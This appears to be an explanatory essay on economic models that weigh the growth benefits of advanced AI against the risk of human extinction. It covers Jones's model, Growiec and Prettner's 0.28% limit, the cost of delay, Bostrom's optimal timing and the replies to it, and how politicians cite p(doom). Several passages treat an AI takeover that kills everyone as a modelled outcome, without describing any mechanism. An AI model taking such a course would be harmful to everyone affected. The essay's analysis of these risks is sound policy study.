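The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tried to work out how large a risk the benefits could justify. The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In his simplest model, running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep running it until the expected loss from another year outweighs the gain, which happens when:

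value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly risk

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States today, it is worth about 6, since a typical estimate is $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction, people should stop using it when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half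 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should stop when the value of a year of life reaches 5. It is already higher than that, so they shouldn't run the AI at all.

Jones's richer model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk that would be worth taking:

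| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ = 2, total well-being in the model's units is 325 without AI and about 341.7 with AI and 10% growth. Building AI is worth the gamble if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, which means the risk of extinction must be below 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350, because when γ is above 1 there is a limit to how good wealth can make a year of life.

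That limit doesn't apply to longer lives. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raises the total to about 458, so the acceptable risk becomes 29%. With γ at 2, the people at 2% and 17% should therefore make opposite choices if AI only makes everyone richer, but both should build it if AI also halves the death rate.

Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens life. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. This is because future generations would lose everything in an extinction, but would also enjoy the longer lives.

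Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people consider extinction much worse, and adopting their view would lower every figure in the table. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

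### A limit of 0.28%, and what safety is worth

Growiec and Prettner get a much lower limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop transformative AI, which would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year if it is aligned and kill everyone immediately if it is not. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

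Most of the gap between Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from how the two models value life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth over 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Changing only that value to 6 in Growiec and Prettner's model raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. People don't act as if a year of life were worth 400 years of consumption, so 0.28% is a poor guide to how much risk they would accept.

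Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much it would be worth paying to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI development. The same objection applies less to these results because they use a γ of 1, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and about 25% to remove a 1% chance of extinction at takeover and another 1% chance fifty years later. By comparison, the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

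The 87.5% is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year and would make up the loss in about seven years. The figure also applies only to removing the risk completely. A government deciding whether to spend another billion dollars needs to know how much risk that billion would remove, which can't be worked out from the model. Still, anyone who thinks that safety research works at all could accept the paper's conclusion that the world spends far too little on it, whether their p(doom) is 2% or 17%.

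### What a year of delay costs

Delay can also buy safety, but people die while they wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of humanity each year. Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of saving everyone then alive. An average person who waits a year has to survive the year, with a probability of 99.25%, and then the launch. Waiting breaks even when:

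0.9925 × (1 − p(doom) after the delay) = 0.80

This gives a p(doom) of 19.4% after the delay, so a one-year delay breaks even for people alive today if it cuts p(doom) by about 0.6 percentage points, from 20%. In a world of 8.2 billion people, about 62 million would die during that year. An immediate launch would have saved 80% of them on average, or 49 million, and cutting the risk by 0.6 points saves the same number.

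The calculation assumes that the launch immediately brings either doom or zoom, while the competing-events formula also allows for neither. It counts everyone's survival equally and gives no value to the extra year people would live before a launch that kills them. It also assumes that safe superintelligence prevents all deaths; if it prevented only some, a delay would lead to fewer avoidable deaths.

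| p(doom) if launched now | Cut needed to justify a one-year delay | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.74 points | 37% |
| 17% | 0.63 points | 3.7% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |

If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the extinction risk, it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points for someone who estimates it at 2% and by 1.7 points for someone who estimates it at 17%. If they count only people alive today, the first should launch now and the second should wait.

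Counting future generations makes delay much easier to justify, because extinction would prevent them from living, while a year of ordinary deaths would not. If they matter nine times as much in total as everyone now alive, the break-even cut at a p(doom) of 20% falls from 0.6 points to 0.06. If they matter ninety-nine times as much, it falls to 0.006.

Other dangers make delay harder to justify, at least if safe superintelligence would end them. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that a nuclear war or pandemic killed everyone, the break-even cut for living people would rise from 0.60 to 0.69 points. If future generations count too and vastly outnumber the living, the break-even cut is about 0.08 points, almost all of it due to this danger rather than ordinary deaths. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the dangers of waiting with the danger of launching. Binder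 was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk, so Binder worries that spreading safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger by persuading them to launch.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a high p(doom) may be worth accepting. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette, because anyone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies",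 since old age kills everyone eventually.

His simplest calculation assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence turned out to be safe, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then lengthen people's lives on average if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is p(doom). This is true for any p(doom) below 97%. If safe superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, p(doom) would have to be below 33%.

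That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long people should wait. If m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, n the rate afterwards, p the initial risk and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, the best delay in years is:

(1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this gives a delay of about eight months. Raising the initial risk to 50% lengthens the delay to over nine years. A shorter delay is better if safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished.

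The answers depend heavily on the assumptions. Discounting future years by 3% lengthens the eight months to 2.6 years. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the same discount changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

The death rate matters even more. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, the constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years. That is over three times the current rate of 0.75%, and it raises the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay from about 0.6 percentage points to about 2.1. Using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is probably too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but 0.75% is more accurate for the next few years. So the case for haste is weaker than his tables suggest, even if only people now alive count.

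Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a sufficiently capable system, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the work. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment.

He also warns that a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. It could also move development to less careful countries or to the military, or become permanent. He finds a pause by the leading developer alone relatively attractive, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But he says leads are currently only a few months, which may be too short for the pause he recommends.

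The best time to launch also differs from person to person. If p(doom) is 20%, a one-year delay is worthwhile for someone with a 5% chance of dying that year only if it cuts the risk by at least 4.2 percentage points, while a cut of about 0.06 points is enough for a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off is a reason to launch sooner.

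### The replies to Bostrom

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's earlier work counted future generations too. In 2013, Bostrom wrote that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that if only living people counted, every past generation should have gambled humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality.

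Bostrom replied that he claims only that this view may be part of a correct one, and so is worth working out. Another commenter defended the focus on living people by citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people asked directly did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. The critic answered that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily. This example is persuasive, and even a modest concern for future people changes the result. If they matter as much in total as everyone now alive, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay halves, from 0.6 points to 0.3.

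Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what living people want. He thinks most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A calculation about people's interests can inform their decision but can't replace it. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want an analysis of the risks.

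Some readers feared that people would treat the paper as an argument for speeding up, although Bostrom says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark (2026) soon summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

### The numbers in politics

Politicians have mostly used p(doom) to argue for slowing down. In a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within a few decades (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Sanders allowed that AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he would rather be safe than sorry. He wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In September he told CBS News that violators should face 20 years in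 prison, the same penalty as for illegally developing nuclear weapons (*Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater"*). President Trump called the alarm a hoax. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

Hinton's estimate supports a one-year pause better than a permanent ban. At a p(doom) of 15%, the pause benefits living people if it removes at least about a twenty-third of the risk, and a much smaller reduction can be enough if future generations count. A ban would have to reduce the risk of doom enough to make up for losing nearly all chance of zoom. Caution alone doesn't settle whether to impose a ban, because disease, ageing and other dangers would continue under one.

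Political debate also tends to drop the conditions attached to these estimates. At a panel that Sanders held in April, all four researchers agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Tegmark put the risk of civilisation collapsing at "a lot higher than 20%" if AI development stays unregulated. If Congress passed a law regulating AI, his estimate of the risk could fall a long way without any change in his views.

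People who oppose regulation can make the reverse mistake by citing low estimates that already assume regulation. Carla, the hypothetical forecaster, puts P(doom) at 3% with a verified international slowdown and 15% without one. She considers a slowdown 25% likely, so her overall estimate is 12%. If politicians took the 12% as a sign that a slowdown was unnecessary and ruled one out, her estimate would rise to 15%. If they instead made one 75% likely, it would fall to 6%. She thinks a slowdown would lower the risk by 12 points, from 15% to 3%. Comparing the 3% with her overall estimate would understate that reduction as 9 points.

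Even her two conditional figures may not measure the effect of a new law. Governments that agree to slow down may also be unusually good at handling AI in other ways. If so, a slowdown that Congress forced on a reluctant administration would help by less than 12 points. Or governments may agree only after a frightening accident, when the danger is already greater, in which case an earlier slowdown would help by more than 12 points. A legislator should therefore ask Carla what she thinks would happen if Congress passed this particular bill, and if it didn't.
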